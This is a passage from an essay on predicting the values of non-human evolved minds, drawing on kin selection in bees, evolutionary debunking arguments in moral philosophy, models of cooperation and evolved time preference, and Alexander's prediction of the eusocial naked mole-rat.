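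Biologists measure kinship as the chance that a gene picked at random from the worker is also in the relative. For a brother, there is a 1/2 chance that the gene came from the worker's mother and a 1/2 chance that she gave him the same copy, which makes 1/4. A full sister has the same 1/4 through the mother plus 1/2 through the father, because he has only one set of genes and gives all of it to every daughter, so her total is 3/4. A half-sister with a different father has only the 1/4 through the mother.

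A worker's son receives a random half of his mother's genes, so he is half as closely related to her sisters as she is. The son of a full sister comes to 3/8 and the son of a half-sister to 1/8. If the queen has mated with *n* males who father equal shares of the workers, a fraction 1/*n* of a worker's sisters are full sisters. Her average relatedness to another worker's son is then

(1/*n*) × 3/8 + (1 − 1/*n*) × 1/8 = 1/8 + 1/(4*n*).

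This falls below the 1/4 for a brother when *n* is greater than 2.

| Males the queen mates with | Relatedness to a brother | Relatedness to another worker's son | What relatedness alone favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | Leaving other workers' eggs alone |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Neither |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Removing other workers' eggs |

Hamilton's rule counts benefits to relatives in proportion to relatedness. By this rule, workers whose queen has mated with ten males gain by destroying each other's eggs, even if the hive as a whole gains nothing. Biologists call this worker policing. A worker is related to her own son by 1/2 however many males the queen has mated with, so each worker would still do best by laying eggs herself while stopping the others. Darwin thought a conscience would grow from this kind of conflict.

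If the women in Darwin's hive kept human heredity, both sexes would have two parents. A woman would then be half as closely related to a sister's son as to a brother with the same mother, however many fathers there were, so relatedness would favour the mother's sons even at *n* = 1.

Real honeybees fit the prediction well. Their queens typically mate with ten or more males, and Visscher (1989) found that in hives with a queen, only about one drone in a thousand was a worker's son. Bumblebees fit it less consistently. As *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* explains, bumblebee queens typically mate once, so workers should prefer their own and each other's sons to the queen's. In *B. wilmattae*, workers do produce most of the males. In its relative *Bombus terrestris*, the queen produces most of them and suppresses the workers until the end of the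 season, when egg-eating and attacks break out and the queen is sometimes killed. The double mating found in some *B. wilmattae* queens can't explain the contrast, because a second mating makes workers less closely related to each other's sons.

Other things must therefore matter besides relatedness. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found that the share of males born to workers did not vary with relatedness as the theory predicts. Workers may police each other because a hive full of egg-layers gets less work done. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) describes this benefit of policing as a gain in colony efficiency. The question is still open, because Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared species again and concluded in favour of relatedness. In ants, a colony's stage of development may also affect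 the amount of conflict, according to *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*.

The dispute bears on Darwin's answer to Cobbe. If policing evolved because it keeps the colony efficient, his phrase "for the good of the community" describes it fairly well. But if it evolved because workers are more closely related to their brothers than to their nephews, the benefit to the community is partly a side effect.

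Policing also differs from the killing Darwin described. It protects brothers at the expense of nephews, whereas his bees kill their brothers. A worker is related to her brother by 1/4 whatever the value of *n*, so the number of fathers can't explain that killing. More likely, workers kill drones because drones keep eating the winter stores when there are no queens left to mate with. Where flowers bloom all year, killing brothers might never have become a sacred duty.

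So a people "reared like hive bees" might or might not destroy their nephews, and they might kill their brothers or have no reason to. A forecaster with only Darwin's sentence could not tell which.

### From bees to doubts about morality

Philosophers have mostly used the bees to debate whether moral truths exist, rather than to predict what other minds would value. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), Michael Ruse and the biologist E. O. Wilson imagined an intelligent alien species whose members sincerely regard cannibalism, incest and the killing of parents as highly moral. They argued that if humans had evolved from different ancestors, we might be just as certain that these acts are moral. They concluded that there are no moral truths outside the evolved mind.

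Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) made the argument more exact. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might feel that circumstances sometimes demanded killing another male's offspring, and the mothers might not hold it against them. If we had evolved more like bonobos, we might feel that all kinds of occasions called for sex with all kinds of partners. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might be devoted to the community and value our own survival only as far as it was useful to the community.

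Street argues against moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. She asks the realist how those truths are related to the evolutionary pressures that shaped our values. If they aren't related, selection pushed our beliefs in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, and it would be an enormous coincidence if we had ended up near it. The other possibility is that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better science. Parents who felt strongly that they should feed their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, whether or not they really should have fed them. She concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

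Sidgwick had already answered an early version of this worry in 1876. He argued that every human faculty, including the one for higher mathematics, is the outcome of a long development, so if such an origin discredits moral beliefs, it discredits all other beliefs too, including the theory of evolution. Lillehammer thinks the reply is powerful but misses the point. The trouble is that moral beliefs not only evolved but could apparently have evolved to be quite different while the moral facts stayed the same. Beliefs about small numbers look safer, because an animal of any species that sees three wolves go into a cave and two come out is in danger if it thinks the cave is empty.

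David Enoch offers moral realists a way to accept a connection between natural selection and moral truth without supposing that anyone perceived moral truths. If survival is at least somewhat good, then selection, which favours creatures that value what helps them survive, will also tend to favour creatures with partly correct values, so the connection needs no coincidence. Critics object that this reply starts from a value judgement, which is the kind of belief under suspicion. A bee could also use the reply just as well, since throwing out the drones helps the hive survive, so it doesn't help us decide whether she or Cobbe is right about the drones.

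Others accept that evolution discredits most moral beliefs but try to save a few. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer agree with Street that selection explains our favouritism towards family and friends, but they don't think it can explain universal benevolence, the principle that everyone's good counts equally. Selection should have worked against this principle, so people who accept it have presumably reasoned their way to it. In *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) replies that all evolutionary accounts of morality are so far only stories about how a belief could have arisen. If such stories are enough to discredit a belief, somebody can tell one about universal benevolence too. If they aren't, both favouritism and universal benevolence survive. He thinks they are enough, because they leave nothing for moral facts to explain.

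Cofnas also attacks a premise that Street shares with Darwin, that an instinct will turn into a moral rule. The standard example is the incest taboo. People who grow up together tend not to find each other attractive, and many writers say the taboo on sex between siblings simply expresses this aversion. But the taboo covers siblings rather than childhood companions, and it condemns other people's conduct, while the aversion governs only one's own. Most people also don't want to eat chalk, yet no moral rule forbids it. Cofnas suggests that instincts mostly shape morality indirectly, by affecting what people want when they have the power to make rules for others.

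Lillehammer's more modest reply is that we can only start from the moral beliefs we have, learn what we can about their causes, and see which survive. Some prejudices won't, but he finds it hard to imagine the process ending with permission to torture the neighbours for fun. This seems a reasonable way to live with moral beliefs, but it doesn't fully answer Street's dilemma, because a thoughtful bee could examine her beliefs with equal care and still think she has a duty to kill her brothers. Anyone who holds that moral truth is the same for both species would still have to explain why the human starting point is better.

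### What the argument needs and what a forecast needs

Street's argument doesn't depend on an accurate account of bees. Intelligent workers would have different duties depending on whether the queen mates once or ten times, but either set of duties would show that evolution could have produced values unlike ours. To forecast what a real hive-dwelling species would care about, we need to know its mating system, its climate and how much idle males burden the colony, but we don't need to settle whether moral realism is true.

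The argument needs a fairly near alternative, because it claims that our beliefs could easily have been different. It is doubtful that humans could easily have been bees, since the two lineages separated more than 500 million years ago. If we could have had different values only by having an entirely different ancestry, a realist might be unconcerned, much as someone who trusts her eyesight isn't troubled by the thought that she might have been a mole. Street's bonobos suit the argument better than her insects because they are among our closest living relatives, so the changes would be smaller. Their different values are also less shocking.

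Cofnas's point about instincts applies to both uses, but it weakens the forecast more. Suppose we knew that an intelligent species had descended from egg-eating workers and that its members still felt an urge to eat their sisters' eggs. They might consider it a duty, treat it as a private weakness like biting one's nails, or pass laws against it because the majority wanted children. A sceptic about morality can accept any of these outcomes, since each gives the species a history unlike ours, but a forecaster has to choose between them, and knowing about the urge isn't enough to do that.

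### Would reflection make the bees milder?

If clear thinking leads any mind to the same moral truths and moves it to act on them, then knowing that a species is intelligent would tell us something about its values, whatever its history. Francis Abbot, a Unitarian minister in Massachusetts, made this claim against Darwin in 1874. The historian Greg Priest recounts that Abbot sent Darwin his essay, which held that all moral beings would arrive at the same principles. Darwin replied that social animals share some instincts, such as not habitually killing each other, because no society could exist without them. Beyond that, he expected obligations to differ between species and saw no reason to call them universal. William James, who later read the letters, sided with Darwin and doubted that any common standard could measure the virtue of a rabbit against that of a lion.

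Darwin's letter allows for some agreement between species, but this agreement comes from the requirements of living together and needs no reflection. Sidgwick's superior bee, by contrast, is supposed to think about the killing of the drones and want to stop.

Whether a clever bee would adopt a milder solution depends on why the bees kill their brothers. If they do it only to save honey, they value the killing instrumentally, and she might find that the hive could store more honey or raise fewer males. She would then adopt that solution without changing her ultimate goal. Lillehammer reads Sidgwick roughly this way, as imagining a bee who sees how the hive could flourish without the deaths. But Darwin wrote that the bees would think the killing a sacred duty. If they had come to value it for its own sake, they would continue even when honey was plentiful, just as a pious family doesn't give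 up fasting after a good harvest.

Sidgwick believed that reflection could also reach ultimate aims. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he set out three principles he thought self-evident: that one should aim at one's own good, that any individual's good matters as much as any other's from the point of view of the universe, and that general rules should apply impartially. If bees could grasp these principles as they might grasp arithmetic, they would have common ground with us. Lillehammer raises several difficulties. One is that the principles are so general that a bee could accept the second and still kill drones, on the grounds that a few deaths in October save forty thousand sisters from starving by March.

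The principles also conflict. Sidgwick never settled what reason requires when a person's own good has to be sacrificed for the general good. A bee philosopher might not see the difficulty. If she resembled Street's social insects, she would hardly care about her own survival apart from the hive's, so she might not find it self-evident that she should look after herself. We can't be sure what such a mind would find obvious. But if different species find different principles obvious, those principles can't lead them to agree.

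Human history offers some evidence about reflection, but only from one species. Michael Huemer argues that societies all over the world have moved towards liberal values, and that the best explanation is people gradually recognising those values as correct. Cofnas thinks it is enough that many people gain from liberal rules and that people in rich, peaceful societies empathise more easily with strangers. Both explanations may be partly right, but we can't infer much about a hive from either. A sterile worker might gain little from individual liberty, and whether she would empathise with drones is the question at issue.

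In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that even a future human society would come to agree on what is good. Agreement also wouldn't be enough unless most people settled on the right view and were moved to act on it. If there are moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't care. If there are none, people can reflect in many ways from many starting points, and there is little reason to expect them to reach the same conclusions. Both problems look worse for bees, whose starting values would be further from ours. Reflection could even remove values that we would like another mind to keep, as Nate Soares argues about kindness.

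Sidgwick may still have been right about some bees. A hive that killed drones only from need, and whose members felt some sympathy for them, would probably stop once it no longer needed to kill. Darwin treated sympathy as part of the social instincts, but he observed that animals extend it only to members of their own group. More intelligence would not determine whether the workers' sympathy covered a brother who had stopped being useful.

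## Derive values from the pressures of selection

Darwin imagined clever bees whose conscience worked much like a human one and differed only in its underlying instincts. A forecaster who doesn't want to assume even that much can start with no assumptions about how the creatures' minds work. The forecaster first works out which behaviour would leave the most descendants in the creatures' conditions, then which preferences would lead a thinking creature to behave that way. Biologists and economists have done this for some very simple situations.

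### When helping survives

Suppose one animal can give another some food. The giver will have one fewer offspring as a result, and the receiver will have five more. Call the giver's loss *c* and the receiver's gain *b*, so *c* = 1 and *b* = 5. If two animals feed each other, each has a net gain of four offspring. If only one gives, it loses one and the other gains five.

When animals meet at random, takers always do better than givers, because both receive about the same amount of food but only givers give any away. The givers eventually disappear, although a population of only givers would have had the most offspring. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) describes five conditions under which giving can still survive.

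| What protects helpers | Condition | Meaning of the symbols | If *b* = 5 and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship (Hamilton's rule) | *r* > *c*/*b* | *r* is the relatedness of giver and receiver | Holds for a half-sister (1/4), fails for a cousin (1/8) |
| Repeated meetings | *w* > *c*/*b* | *w* is the chance that the same two meet again | Holds if *w* is above 0.2 |
| Reputation | *q* > *c*/*b* | *q* is the chance of knowing how the other has behaved | Holds if *q* is above 0.2 |
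| Networks | *b*/*c* > *d* | *d* is the average number of neighbours | Holds for four neighbours, fails for six |
| Group competition | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | *n* is the largest size a group can reach, *m* the number of groups | Holds for ten groups of 20 (5 > 3), fails for ten groups of 50 (5 < 6) |

Hamilton's rule follows from counting copies of a gene. Suppose a rare gene makes its bearer feed a relative, and each gift leaves the bearer with *c* fewer offspring and the relative with *b* more. The relative has probability *r* of carrying the same gene, so the gift adds an average of *rb* offspring to carriers of the gene. The gene spreads if *rb* is greater than *c*. If *b* is 5 and *c* is 1, it spreads when the relative is a full sister (0.5 × 5 = 2.5) but not when the relative is a cousin (0.125 × 5 = 0.625). The animal doesn't have to know who its relatives are, as long as its help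 reaches them often enough.

The condition for repeated meetings comes from a strategy called tit-for-tat, which helps at the first meeting and afterwards copies whatever the other animal did last time. Two such animals gain *b* − *c* = 4 each at every meeting, and they can expect 1/(1 − *w*) meetings. If *w* is 0.5, they can expect two meetings and a gain of 8 each. A cheat gains 5 at the first meeting and nothing afterwards, so it does worse than a helper. If *w* is only 0.1, each helper can expect about 4.4, and the cheat does better. Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes, because one accidental refusal sets off a long run of retaliation. A more generous strategy, which helps after a refusal with probability 1 − *c*/*b* (0.8 here), does better. Selection can therefore favour a good deal of forgiveness in creatures that often misjudge each other.

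Reputation can sustain helping between individuals who never meet again, because others learn how each has behaved. Among helpers who refuse only known cheats, a helper gains 4 per round and a cheat gains 5 × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that the cheat is recognized. The cheat gains less than the helper once *q* passes 0.2. Reputation is mentally demanding, since somebody has to watch, remember and pass the news on. In a network, helpers do well by living next to each other. In the group model, takers outbreed givers inside every mixed group, but groups of givers grow faster and split more often, and each split pushes another group out. The network and group conditions are exact only when the game has a small effect on the number of offspring.

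When the kinship, network or group condition holds, helpers do better than takers whether they are common or rare. The conditions for repeated meetings and reputation show only that helpers can persist once most of the population helps. A single tit-for-tat player among cheats gives away one meal and gets nothing back. So a forecaster who learns that some alien species has *w* = 0.9 knows that cooperation could last there, but not that it ever started. All five conditions also concern only help that is a net loss to the helper, so they aren't needed to explain why two animals drive off a predator that threatens them both.

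### From behaviour to preferences

The animals in these models follow fixed rules, but a thinking creature has preferences and works out what to do. The next step is therefore to ask which preferences selection would favor.

In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) let individuals start with almost any preferences, including selfishness, generosity, dislike of inequality or attachment to one course of action. Individuals meet in pairs, and each does whatever best satisfies its own preferences, given correct beliefs about how others in the population behave. Which preferences spread depends only on the resulting payoffs, counted in offspring.

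Which values selection favors depends a lot on how often individuals who share a value meet each other. The index of assortativity is the chance that an individual with a new value has a partner who shares it, when the value is extremely rare. If partners meet at random, the index is zero. Between siblings it is 1/2, because when one child gets the rare value from a parent, a brother or sister has an even chance of getting it from the same parent. The arithmetic is the same whether parents pass the value on through genes or by teaching. The index can also be above zero for unrelated partners. Alger and Weibull imagine business schools with classes of a hundred, where a teacher's new ideas about ethics influence forty students and half of all graduates go into partnership with a classmate. The index is then 39/99 × 1/2, or about 0.2.

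Their main result is that selection favours individuals who maximise

(1 − *k*) × π(*x*, *y*) + *k* × π(*x*, *x*),

where π(*x*, *y*) is the payoff from doing *x* when the partner does *y*, and *k* is equal to the index of assortativity. The first term is ordinary self-interest. The second is the payoff the individual would get if everyone acted as it does, which resembles Kant's rule of acting only on principles that one could will everybody to follow. For that reason Alger and Weibull call *k* the degree of morality.

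There is a simple reason why blind selection should arrive at something like Kant's ethics. Suppose a few mutants do *x* in a population where everyone else does *y*. A mutant meets an ordinary partner with probability 1 − *k* and another mutant with probability *k*, so its average payoff is the expression above. If the existing population already maximises that expression, mutants have no better action to try.

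The food-sharing case gives a neat condition. Let *x* be the probability that an individual helps and *y* the probability that its partner does. The individual's payoff is *by* − *cx*. If everyone acted as it does, its payoff would be *bx* − *cx*. It therefore maximises

(1 − *k*)(*by* − *cx*) + *k*(*bx* − *cx*) = (1 − *k*)*by* + (*kb* − *c*)*x*.

Only the last term depends on its own choice, so it helps when *kb* is greater than *c*. Between siblings, where *k* is 1/2, this is Hamilton's rule again. For a favour between the business graduates, *b* has to be more than about five times *c*.

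The theorem behind this assumes that the population is large, newcomers are rare, and nobody can see anyone else's preferences or choose a partner. The situation must look the same from both sides, or chance must assign the two roles with equal probability. Payoffs and preferences must vary continuously with the actions, and the range of possible actions must have no gaps or missing endpoints. The favoured type must also have a single best reply to its own way of behaving. Under these assumptions, it can resist any newcomer that behaves differently. Newcomers can displace another type if that type has only one way of behaving among its own kind, the favoured type would not behave that way, and for every possible action there could be a mutant committed to it.

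The ban on choosing partners is probably the hardest of these to accept for an intelligent species, since choosing partners is much of what social animals do. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) drops the ban and finds that different preferences prevail. Individuals sort themselves by whatever labels they can see, and the successful types are "parochial efficient", meaning they do what is best for the pair when matched with their own kind. The original formula also may not describe people well. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that if payoffs are just money, such preferences depend only on outcomes and so cannot explain several regular experimental findings.

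Even under the original assumptions, the same creature's *k* can be high in family dealings and close to zero in a market of strangers, because the index differs between the two. Alger and Weibull also consider the case where groups are visible and a new value starts out in only one of them. Their model then predicts some morality among members of the same group and none toward outsiders.

### How impatient would it be?

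Selection affects how creatures weigh present against future benefits, as well as how they treat each other. Every animal that builds a nest gives up something now for a benefit later, and how much it is willing to give up for that benefit is one of its values.

In 1994 the anthropologist Alan Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, derived a figure for humans. He assumed that human preferences had settled at a point where no mutation affecting them would spread. A mother can use some resource herself or save it for her daughter, who will receive it one generation later, when she is as old as her mother is now. At the same age the two have the same prospects of further offspring. But the daughter carries only half of her mother's genes, so the saved resource has to do her twice as much good. If the population is growing, any one birth matters less later on, and the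 return has to make up for that as well. Spread over a generation of *T* years, with population growth at rate *g*, this gives a yearly rate of

(ln 2)/*T* + *g*.

Assuming no growth and a generation of 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, the rate is ln 2 (0.693) divided by 28.9, or about 2.4% a year. Rogers thought this agreed fairly well with long-term interest rates after inflation. The ln 2 appears only because children inherit half of each parent's genes, so it would vanish in a species that reproduced by cloning.

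He also built a fuller model, in which nobody knows in advance which relative will be alive to benefit. Using birth records from nineteenth-century Utah, he found that a woman of 20 should value a gain in survival at 40 only about half as much as the same gain now. The model also predicts that young adults will be more impatient than their elders over short delays. He cites young adults' high crime rates as evidence, though these could have many other causes.

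The figure of about 2% has not held up well. In a comment on the paper, Robson and Szentes (2008) object that mothers can make such gifts at different ages. A mother of 20 can save for her newborn to use at 20, and a mother of 30 can save for hers to use at 30. By the reasoning above, the first gift breaks even at 3.5% a year and the second at 2.3%. No single interest rate can balance both, so selection would usually set most such gifts to zero, and gifts that aren't made can't determine the rate. In their worked example, mothers pass resources to their daughters, but the daughters use them at a younger age than their mothers were. Robson and Szentes also object that the calculation treats all offspring as having the same prospects, although a daughter who inherits more has better ones, and that it omits the chance of dying before the benefit arrives. They still support the general approach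 of deriving preferences from reproductive success.

Later models add other factors to the discount rate. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2009) concludes that the rate should equal the population's growth rate plus its death rate if dangers strike individuals separately, and should be higher if a drought or plague can cut everyone's chances of survival at once. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that impatience is probably lowest in the middle of life, which doesn't match the pattern Rogers found. The models also disagree about whether a dangerous life makes a species impatient. In Rogers's model, raising life expectancy from about 20 to about 80 years hardly changed the result, because a stable population with more deaths must also have more births, which makes each survivor's later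 years more fertile. Some estimates of people's actual discount rates run from 12 to 20% a year, so the simplest formula is missing something, at least for humans.

### Two invented species

Suppose a solitary hunter, the sand-layer, lays two hundred eggs in warm sand, covers them and never comes back. The young scatter as soon as they hatch. Adults meet to mate and otherwise avoid each other, and 30% of them die each year. Suppose another species, the band-dweller, lives in bands of about twenty, with ten bands to a valley. Births are rare, the whole band raises each child, and only 2% of adults die each year.

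Hamilton's rule favours sacrifice by the sand-layer when she lays her eggs. All the eggs in the nest are her own, with a relatedness of 1/2, so selection will favour taking trouble over where to lay them, even at some harm to herself. After that, selection gives her almost no reason to help anyone nearby. If one in five hundred of the young she comes across is hers and the rest are unrelated, her average relatedness to them is 0.001, so selection would favour feeding one only if that helped it more than a thousand times as much as it harmed her. If she has one chance in fifty of meeting the same adult again, a favour would have to help that adult more than fifty times as much as it harmed her. Sand-layers also have no competing groups and don't gossip. We can reasonably predict that they rarely make sacrifices for each other.

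It doesn't follow that a sand-layer loves her eggs. A taste for warm sand would be enough, like the egg-scatterers' liking for clean gravel.

It also doesn't follow that she is selfish in any deep sense. Alger and Weibull show that when an individual's payoff doesn't depend on what others do, every degree of morality leads to the same actions, so selection favours neither selfish creatures nor principled ones. Much of a sand-layer's life is like that. Selection may well have made her ruthless in her few contests over mates or hunting grounds, but it has had little chance to shape how she would treat a neighbour. If clever sand-layers came to live in towns, the way they treated each other would probably be a by-product of something else, and nobody could predict it from these formulas.

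The sand-layer's impatience is easier to guess, if Robson and Samuelson are right. With no population growth, she would discount the future at 30% a year, so she would value a benefit five years away at roughly a quarter of its immediate value. The rate would be higher if storms sometimes killed adults along the whole coast. The formula based on mothers and daughters doesn't apply here, because a sand-layer will never find her daughters and so can't save anything for them.

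Several conditions favour helping among band-dwellers. Members who meet every day might have a *w* of 0.99, so the recipient of a favour only has to gain slightly more than the helper loses. Competition between ten bands of twenty would protect helping if the gain were more than three times the loss. If average relatedness within a band were 0.15, kinship alone would require a gain nearly seven times the loss. These thresholds come from separate models, so a forecaster can't add them together, but meeting one of them is enough. Help within the band is a fairly safe prediction as long as it got started, and kinship could have started it between mothers and children.

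How bands would treat each other is less clear. If everyone can tell who belongs to which band, the model of visible groups gives a *k* of zero for outsiders, which means indifference rather than hatred. A band-dweller would rob outsiders or trade with them, depending on which benefited it in that valley. As with the octopuses, none of this predicts a rule for dividing things up.

With a death rate of 2% and no growth, the band-dweller should discount the future at about 2% a year. The mother-and-daughter formula also gives about 2% if generations last 35 years, but the agreement is a coincidence. If the species reproduced by cloning, that formula would give zero, while the sum of the growth and death rates would still be 2%. Taken literally, a 2% rate makes a benefit five hundred years away worth about 1/22,000 of the same benefit today. Band-dwellers might still care what became of their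 valley, because none of their ancestors had to choose between a meal and the state of the valley in five hundred years, so selection never acted on that choice directly.

### Would it help, or would it care?

If the forecast for the band-dweller is right, one of them might give half her catch to a sick neighbour. She may want the neighbour to get well, think that everyone ought to feed the sick, expect to be ill herself next winter, or dread what the others would say if she ate alone. Any of these motives would lead her to share the fish under the right conditions, and selection acts on the sharing rather than the motive.

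The mathematics has the same gap. An altruist who adds *k* times her partner's payoff to her own maximises (*by* − *cx*) + *k*(*bx* − *cy*). The part that depends on her own choice is (*kb* − *c*)*x*, the same as for the agent who asks what would happen if everyone acted likewise, so the two help in exactly the same cases. The theorem protects the favoured type only against newcomers who behave differently, which leaves room for any number of types that behave alike for other reasons. Sometimes a completely selfish type is among them. In a game that Alger and Weibull work through, two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 3 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 while the cooperator gets 2. Anyone with a *k* below 1/4 defects in that game, just as a completely selfish player does.

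The motives lead to different behavior when circumstances change. In another of their examples, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested, two people have to make opposite choices, like drivers meeting at a narrow bridge. If one goes and the other waits, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. Otherwise neither gets anything. In one country everybody always goes, so they all get nothing. A visitor with a *k* of 1 does what would be best if everyone did it, which is to go half the time at random. A purely selfish visitor always waits, because 1 is better than 0, and so does an altruist. The locals would rather meet the selfish visitor, who always lets them cross, than the principled one, who does so only half the time.

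The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains a related distinction that philosophers draw between two meanings of altruism. To a biologist, an animal acts altruistically if it lowers its own reproductive success and raises another's. On the usual philosophical account, altruism means having someone else's well-being as a terminal value. Neither implies the other. An organism with no mind can be a biological altruist, and honeybee workers can police each other's eggs without concern for the queen's sons. A father who wants his daughter to be happy for her own sake is an altruist in the philosopher's sense, but helping her usually raises his own reproductive success, so a biologist wouldn't call it altruism.

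A forecaster who predicts that a creature would cooperate therefore needs a further premise, about how it comes to have its desires, to conclude that it would care. One possible premise is that caring directly takes less effort than calculating the benefits, or is more reliable. A parent who simply wants her child fed doesn't have to work out each time what she will gain, and won't stop feeding the child if she miscalculates. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in 1998 that evolution does favour altruistic desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* list a critique by Stephen Stich and a response to it by Armin Schulz, so the matter is still in dispute. The premise also looks weaker for a very clever species, which could calculate the benefits easily.

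Learning is another possible route. If elders reward a young member of a band whenever she shares, she might come to want her neighbours fed even when nobody is looking. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz accept a desire like this as a form of altruism, although she has it only because sharing once brought her rewards. But the same rewards could teach her to want the praise, or to share only where others can see. Which of these she learns depends on how her brain learns, and a forecaster could not infer that from conditions for cooperation such as the death rate or the size of the band.

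## Check the derivation against real species

The sand-layer and the band-dweller are invented, so nobody can observe whether they behave as the formulas suggest. But real animals live under similar conditions, and a good derivation should be right about some species that its author knew nothing about. Richard Alexander, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Michigan, produced such a derivation in the 1970s.

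### A mammal that lives like termites

Biologists call a species eusocial if only a few of its members breed, the others help raise the young, and parents live alongside their grown offspring. In the early 1970s they knew of many eusocial insects but no eusocial vertebrate. Alexander argued in 1974 that parental care contributed more to the evolution of eusociality than the close kinship between sister bees did. His critics pointed out that birds and mammals are devoted parents, so if he was right, some of them should be eusocial too.

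Braude (1997), in *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality*, recounts how Alexander worked out what a eusocial vertebrate would be like if there were one, when he could have simply answered that birds and mammals have far fewer species than insects and have had less time. He started from termites that nest inside logs. Their nest is safe, they can enlarge it, and they can reach plenty of food nearby without much danger. Few logs are big enough for a colony of vertebrates, so the animal would have to live underground, which suggested a mammal and probably a rodent. It would eat large tubers, because grubs and small roots are too scattered to feed a colony. Plants grow large tubers to survive dry seasons, so it would live in the tropics where wet and dry seasons alternate. The soil would be hard clay, which keeps out digging predators, and the most likely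 place was the open woodland or scrub of Africa. Its main enemy would be something like a snake, which can get into a burrow but can't get past one or two brave defenders.

Alexander described this animal in lectures at seven American universities in 1975 and 1976. In Flagstaff, Arizona, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told him it was a "perfect description" of the naked mole-rat, a burrowing rodent from East Africa. Jennifer Jarvis had studied the animal's ecology and physiology, but nobody knew anything about its social life. Her paper *Eusociality in a mammal* (Jarvis, 1981) then reported on a captive colony of 40 in which only one female bred. The rest, male and female, fell into two or three groups that differed in body size and in the work they did.

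Most of the twelve points in Alexander's model only helped Vaughan identify the animal. Nobody yet knew whether that animal was eusocial, so the test had one result, not twelve. That result is still impressive, because well under 1% of mammal species are eusocial and one picked at random would almost certainly have failed. But the test wasn't fully independent, since Gadagkar (2021), in *The Unlikely Stardom of the Naked Mole Rat*, writes that Alexander's lectures influenced Jarvis. Someone who knows what a theory predicts may look harder for it, though expectation alone could hardly have stopped the other females from breeding.

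Later work corrected much of the early picture. In *Surprisingly long survival of premature conclusions about naked mole-rat biology*, Braude, Holtze and colleagues (2021) list 28 mistaken beliefs about the species. They doubt that non-breeding animals form fixed castes, because they change their behaviour when the colony changes. Most females can also become queens, unlike most female termite workers. However, in *Morphological castes in a vertebrate*, O'Riain, Jarvis, Alexander and colleagues (2000) found that the vertebrae of a female's lower back lengthen once she starts to reproduce.

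One mistake many writers made was to explain the mole-rats' helpfulness by inbreeding, which would make colony members so closely related that they easily satisfied Hamilton's rule. The early genetic samples came mostly from an unusual population in southern Kenya, which had crossed the Athi River only about a century before and had gone through a period of very small numbers. Later samples from north of the river showed no inbreeding. When one researcher put two brother-and-sister pairs together, the animals that went on to breed never chose their siblings.

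It is also unclear whether Alexander had the right reasons. Braude and colleagues find no single pressure that explains group living across burrowing rodents, and note that group living is more common among mammals above ground. *Are naked and common mole-rats eusocial and if so, why?* (Burda, Honeycutt and Begall, 2000) rejects a related theory, that scattered food in dry country made mole-rats eusocial. Alexander may have described the right animal but been partly wrong about why it became eusocial. That would matter to anyone applying his conditions to another planet, where only the reasons would still apply.

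His model also left out what mole-rats want. Science News' *Naked and Not* reports that females in a colony without a queen sometimes fought for over a year, and contenders often killed each other. NOMIS Foundation's *Can naked mole rats peacefully hand over power?* (2026) reports that Janelle Ayres and colleagues at the Salk Institute found that a new queen can also take over peacefully. Alexander could not have predicted from his twelve points which to expect. He predicted a social structure from an environment, but someone forecasting values also has to predict what the animals in that structure want.

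### Does evolution repeat itself?

Alexander extrapolated from termites to a rodent, both of which live on Earth. To reason about aliens, a forecaster needs to know roughly how often evolution reaches the same result from different starting points. Biologists call it convergence when separate lineages evolve the same trait independently, and contingency when an outcome depends on details of history that could easily have been different.

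In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould stressed the contingency of evolution. He imagined replaying the tape of life and wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again." Blount, Lenski and Losos explain in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) that Gould combined two ideas. The first is that evolution could turn out differently even from an identical start, and the second is that a slightly different start could lead to a very different outcome. Aliens would not share our starting point, so a forecaster has to consider both.

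National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* describes the opposite view, that a replay of evolution would produce much the same result, with only minor details changed. Its best-known defender is Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist who has collected many cases of convergence. A favourite example is the camera eye, which uses a lens to focus an image on a retina and evolved separately in octopuses and vertebrates.

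Each side can produce a long list of examples. Jonathan Losos, who studies lizards that evolved similar body types on several Caribbean islands, says in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* that "It's not useful just to keep adding to the two lists", and asks why convergence happens in some cases and not in others. His 2018 review with Blount and Lenski tentatively concludes that close relatives evolve the same solution more often than distant ones do. For example, woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, are distant relatives that both dig grubs out of dead wood. The woodpecker uses its beak, but the aye-aye is a primate and has no beak, so it uses its fingers.

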